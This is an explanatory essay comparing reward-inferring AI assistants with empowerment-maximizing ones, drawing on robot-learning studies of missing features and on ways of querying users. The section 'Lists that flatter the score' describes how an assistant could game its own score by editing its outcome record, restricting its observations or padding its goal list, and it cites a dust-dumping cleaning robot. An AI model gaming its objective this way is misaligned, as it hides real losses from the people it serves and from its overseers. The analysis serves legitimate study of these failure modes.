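If a list of states already contains a judgment about what matters, an assistant that avoids reward inference may not have avoided much. A common form of reward inference makes the two jobs easy to compare. It describes each situation $s$ by features, such as the temperature of a room or the distance from a robot's arm to a laptop, and assumes that the person's reward is a weighted sum of them:

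$$R(s) = w_1\phi_1(s) + \dots + w_k\phi_k(s).$$

The designer supplies the features $\phi_i$, and the assistant estimates the weights $w_i$ from the person's behavior. An empowerment-maximizing assistant also needs features, because its record $f(s)$ can be the list of their values, but it never estimates the weights. The dispute is about how hard estimating the weights is and what the assistant loses by not doing it.

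### What an assistant saves by ignoring the weights

Suppose one resident of a care home likes a warm bedroom and another likes a cool one. Their preferences put opposite weights on temperature, but both depend on the same feature. An assistant that counts different temperatures as different outcomes has a reason to put the thermostat within each resident's reach, without having to learn who prefers which temperature. The same list of features can therefore serve many people who disagree about which outcome is better, as long as they agree that the difference matters.

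A wrong weight can also do more harm than no weight. If the assistant misjudges the sign, it heats the room for someone who wants it cool. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* gives several reasons to expect such mistakes: people may act against their own goals, not know what their goals are, or change their minds.

A list of features is also easier to review in advance. A company could publish it before anyone uses the assistant, and a disability organization could reply that privacy is missing. The weights for a particular user exist only after the assistant has observed her, and checking them requires looking into her private life.

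### What the weights were for

People also disagree about whether a difference matters at all. The mosaic designer cares how the tiles are arranged, and the woman who wants lunch doesn't. Reward inference can use the same long list of features for both, because it can learn a large weight on the tiles for the mosaic designer and a weight near zero for the other woman. An assistant that counts states has no weights to shrink, so every feature on the list adds outcomes for everyone. Its designer has a smaller job than the designer of a reward inference system, but has to do it more accurately.

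Long lists of features have drawbacks for reward inference too. Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2023) reviewed more than 100 papers on how robots represent their tasks in *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*. They consider it unrealistic to specify in advance every feature that may matter to a person. But a robot that learns directly from raw observations needs a lot of varied data and may base its behavior on coincidences in it. They conclude that better-structured representations improve performance but always require more human effort.

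They also propose a way to score a robot's representation $\phi_R$ against a person's own representation $\phi_H$. In slightly simplified notation,

$$\psi(\phi_R, \phi_H) = -\min_F \sum_s \big\|F^\top \phi_R(s) - \phi_H(s)\big\|^2 - \lambda \dim(\phi_R).$$

Here $F$ is the best linear translation from the robot's description into the person's. The first term lowers the score when the translation fails because the robot's description lacks something the person uses. The second lowers it for every extra number the robot keeps track of. These terms correspond to the two errors an empowerment-maximizing assistant can make: missing options people want and adding options nobody wants. The designer sets their relative weight by choosing $\lambda$.

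By this standard, a designer can't grade a list without knowing how the person sees the task, which is a large part of knowing what she wants. The formula also compares the robot with only one $\phi_H$, but the two women with the tiles have different ones.

### When reward inference lacks a feature

Defenders of empowerment can reply that reward inference also depends on its list. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, studied what happens when a person cares about something the robot's features leave out. The usual method assumes that some set of weights explains her behavior and looks for the best one. Theirs also estimates how well the best one explains it. The probability of her input $u$, given the weights $w$, is

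$$P(u \mid w, \beta) \propto e^{-\beta\, C_w(u)},$$

where $C_w$ is the cost of the resulting motion under those weights. A large $\beta$ means that she acts almost perfectly according to $w$, and $\beta = 0$ means that she might as well be acting at random. If only small values of $\beta$ fit, whatever the weights, then the list probably lacks something.

Twelve people guided a robot arm carrying a cup of coffee from a cupboard to a table, over a laptop. The robot's features included the distance to the laptop but not the distance to the person. When the participants tried to protect the laptop, the robot inferred the right weights with high confidence from 10 of the 12 demonstrations. When they tried to keep the coffee away from their own bodies, no weights fit well and its confidence was low, as the researchers had hoped.

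In another arrangement, though, some of the paths that avoided the person also happened to avoid the laptop. From one such path, the robot inferred with high confidence that the person wanted to protect the laptop. A missing feature can therefore give a robot a false belief about a feature on its list, and the confidence estimate doesn't always reveal the error. Pooling all 12 demonstrations helped, because other participants had taken paths without regard to the laptop.

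A second study asked 12 people to push the arm while it moved, to correct either its height above the table or the angle of the cup. In half of the tasks, the robot had no feature for what they were correcting. A robot that learned less from corrections it couldn't explain ended up significantly closer to the desired motion in those tasks, and did no worse in the others. Participants also noticed fewer unwanted changes, but they didn't rate the robot as significantly better at doing the task the way they wanted. That makes sense, because the method reduces how much the robot learns wrongly but doesn't supply the missing feature. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018), which introduced the idea, lists the inability to supply missing features as its main limitation.

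### The same door missing from both assistants

The case of the woman who uses a wheelchair and lives with relatives shows how the two kinds of assistant compare when both lack the same information. Both record which of four rooms she is in, but not whether its door is closed. Suppose she spends 70% of her evenings in the bedroom and 10% in each of the other rooms, because her relatives respect a closed door only in the bedroom. If someone then removes all the doors, the bedroom loses its advantage and she starts using the four rooms equally.

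The reward-inferring assistant in this example assumes that she picks a room with probability proportional to $e^{r}$, where $r$ is the room's reward to her. Everything else is deterministic.

| What the assistant calculates | With doors | Without doors |
|---|---|---|
| Potential empowerment (what she could do) | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Effective empowerment (what she does) | 1.36 bits | 2 bits |
| Inferred reward | Bedroom worth $\ln 7 \approx 1.95$ more than any other room | All rooms worth the same |

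Potential empowerment does not change after the loss. Effective empowerment is a worse measure here because it increases. She used to have a strong reason to choose one room, which made her behavior predictable. Without that reason, her behavior is less predictable, so she appears to have more influence.

The reward-inferring assistant has wrongly concluded that she loves the bedroom. It might take her there when she would rather eat with her family, or remove the doors itself if that made the bedroom quicker to reach. Its confidence estimate would not reveal the error at this stage, since a preference for the bedroom fits her behavior perfectly.

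But once the doors are gone, this assistant gets some evidence of its mistake. If she spends 5 of the next 20 evenings in the bedroom and 15 elsewhere, that pattern is about 5,400 times as probable for someone with no favorite room as for someone with the tastes it inferred. The assistant could ask her what had changed. If it only updates its estimate, it will infer that her tastes have shifted and learn nothing about privacy.

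So the empowerment-maximizing assistant is less likely to push her toward a particular room, but the reward-inferring one is more likely to find out that something is wrong. Which mistake is worse depends on how much the assistant does without asking and whether anyone looks into the surprises.

### Asking people which features matter

Watching someone more closely doesn't necessarily show which features she cares about. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, explain why with a model in which people pay more attention to some features than to others. In slightly different notation, the probability that a person demonstrates a motion $\tau$ is

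$$P(\tau) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i w_i \phi_i(\tau)\Big),$$

where $\alpha_i$ is how consistently she attends to feature $i$. Only the product $\alpha_i w_i$ affects her behavior. If it is zero, she may not care about the feature, or she may care and have been too busy keeping the coffee upright.

Their robot looks for features that vary widely across demonstrations, compared with how much they vary in simulations where the robot does or doesn't optimize them. It then tells the person which features it is unsure how to handle, such as the distance to the laptop, and asks for new demonstrations. In a study with a real robot arm, people gave more informative demonstrations after such an explanation than after no guidance or after just watching the robot move.

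Giving more demonstrations is hard for someone who has already struggled to give good ones. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) therefore has the robot show the person two motions and ask which one they prefer. The robot keeps what it learned about the well-demonstrated features, starts over on the doubtful ones, and assumes that the irrelevant ones have weights near zero. It then picks the pair of motions from which it expects to learn the most, and asks the person to focus on the doubtful features.

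In simulation, a robot arm that had been given 10 imperfect demonstrations carried a utensil or a cup past four features that mattered and four objects that didn't. When the robot could ask only a few questions, the new starting point gave results up to 30.8% better than the standard method. In the user study, the new starting point and the request to concentrate on the doubtful features each significantly improved the weights the robot recovered, and the two worked better together than alone.

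This is good evidence that a few well-chosen questions can replace a lot of guessing about weights, but weaker evidence about the list of features. Both papers assume a set of candidate features and use a language model to judge which are relevant to the task. The list therefore comes from general knowledge about people, and the individual only supplies the weights. If the language model leaves out privacy, the robot won't ask about the doors.

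Other methods come closer to asking people about the representation directly. In *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (2025), people say in which of two situations the robot better respects a single named feature. They can also say the two are equivalent, which shows which changes shouldn't affect that feature. *What Matters to You?* (2023) compares a robot's representation with a person's by checking whether the same one of two videos is more similar to a third in both. Neither method asks people which situation they like better.

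An empowerment-maximizing assistant could use such answers to decide which states to merge. If the woman who wants lunch says that two arrangements of the tiles are the same in every way she cares about, the assistant can count them as one outcome. Asking about every pair of the 32 arrangements would take 496 questions, so a network would have to generalize from her answers to a few of them. Researchers built these methods to learn rewards, so they would need separate tests in an assistant that counts states. The assistant would also lose some of its original appeal, because it would again need information about a particular person.

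### Lists that flatter the score

Some lists are wrong because somebody benefits from the error. By the data-processing inequality, a finer record of outcomes never lowers a person's score. An assistant that could edit its own record might therefore raise the score by logging every key the person presses and counting each log as a different outcome. A company whose product takes away people's privacy may instead benefit from leaving doors off the list, because the product then looks harmless.

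*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* warns that an assistant could gain by restricting its own observations. The inequality does not rule this out, because it applies only to the record of the *outcome*, where seeing less should lower the score. Hiding part of the starting situation can raise effective empowerment, as a simple case shows.

Suppose it rains on half of all mornings, and a man takes his umbrella exactly when it does. If the assistant sees the rain, knowing whether he took his umbrella doesn't help it predict whether the streets will be wet, so the mutual information is 0. If the assistant turns its camera away from the window in the morning and looks at the streets later, the umbrella predicts wet streets perfectly and the score is 1 bit, as if he controlled the weather. Potential empowerment avoids this error because it is calculated as if he chose whether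 to take the umbrella without regard to the rain.

Heitzig and Potham worry about "wishful thinking", particularly in the assistant's model of how people behave. In their menu example, with five options and the settings they prefer, a person's power is 1.8 bits if $\beta = 3$. If the assistant assumes she makes fewer mistakes and sets $\beta = 5$, it calculates her power as 2.2 bits, though she is just as error-prone. As a partial safeguard, they have the assistant favor high-scoring actions without always taking the highest-scoring one. This limits how far it exploits an error in the model but doesn't correct the error.

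Padding a goal family can hide real losses as well as inflate the score. Suppose a person can reliably attain two goals and is about to lose one of them. Her power will fall from 1 bit to 0. If the assistant adds 14 goals that come true whatever happens, such as the sun rising tomorrow, the same loss takes her from $\log_2 16$ to $\log_2 15$, a drop of only 0.09 bits. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues announce a companion manuscript on this kind of gaming that includes a change to the system's architecture to prevent it, but the manuscript does not appear to be public yet. An obvious precaution is to keep the list of goals where the assistant can't change it, but that is harder when the list comes from a world model that the assistant keeps training.

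Reward-based robots can exploit a poor representation too. The 2023 review by Bobu and colleagues uses the familiar example of a robot rewarded for the amount of dust it sweeps up. The robot can dump the dust back on the floor and sweep it up again, because its representation includes the dust collected but not the dust added.

### Learning a little about what someone wants

The two approaches can also be mixed. Heitzig and Potham suggest replacing the plain sum over goals with an average that depends on how likely the person is to have each one. If $b(g)$ is the assistant's current probability that she has goal $g$, the score becomes

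$$\log_2 \sum_g b(g)\, C_g(s)^{\zeta}.$$

When all $N$ goals are equally likely, this is her power minus the constant $\log_2 N$, so the assistant ranks situations as it did before. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also interpret power as a measure of how likely she would be to succeed if her goal were drawn at random from the list. When $b$ puts all its probability on one goal, the assistant helps her attain it.

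In between, the assistant updates $b$ as it watches her. One simple way to control how fast it learns is

$$b_{\text{new}}(g) \propto b(g)\, P(a \mid s, g)^{\eta},$$

where $P(a \mid s, g)$ is how likely she would be to take action $a$ if she had goal $g$. With $\eta = 0$ the assistant never learns and stays goal-agnostic, and with $\eta = 1$ it follows the ordinary rule for updating probabilities.

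Take the woman whose assistant could raise her chance of getting lunch from 0.6 to 0.9 by lowering her chance of reaching the garden from 0.4 to 0.1. With $\zeta = 2$, it blocks her path to the garden unless the garden is more than three times as likely as lunch to be her goal. Suppose the two goals start out equally likely, and she takes a step that is four times as likely if she wants the garden. With $\eta = 1$, one such step is enough to keep the assistant from blocking her path. With $\eta = \tfrac12$, it takes two such steps, and with $\eta = 0$, the assistant blocks her path no matter how many she takes.

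Updating also helps with clutter. Suppose the list contains four places and all 32 tile patterns, each equally likely at first. Unlocking the door makes three more places reachable, while handing over the tiles lets her make any of the 32 patterns, so the assistant starts out favoring the tiles. If she twice does something that is four times as likely if she wants to go somewhere as if she wants to make a pattern, the odds in favor of the door rise from 3:32 to 48:32, and the assistant unlocks it without anyone having to edit the list.

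Omissions are harder to fix. A goal that isn't on the list has a probability of zero, and no evidence can raise it. A listed goal can also lose probability for the wrong reason. The woman with a bad hip stays in because of the steps outside her door. If the assistant's model of her behavior includes the steps, staying in is about equally likely whether or not she wants to visit the library, so $b$ hardly changes. But if the model leaves out the steps and predicts that a person who wanted to visit the library would stay in on only 80% of days, while anyone else would always stay in, a month at home cuts the odds that she wants to go by a factor of about 800.

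Heitzig and Potham mention an unlearning rate as well as a learning rate. The assistant could regularly move some probability back toward the goals it has nearly ruled out, which would keep the library in the calculation and allow for the person changing their mind. But somebody has to set that rate, and a high one also brings the tiles back into the calculation.

They also describe a different combination, in which the assistant infers what its user wants and helps with that, but may take only actions that aren't expected to reduce people's power in the long run. This would stop it from sacrificing listed goals because of a mistaken guess about her wishes. The assistant could still take down the doors if the list recorded only which room she was in.
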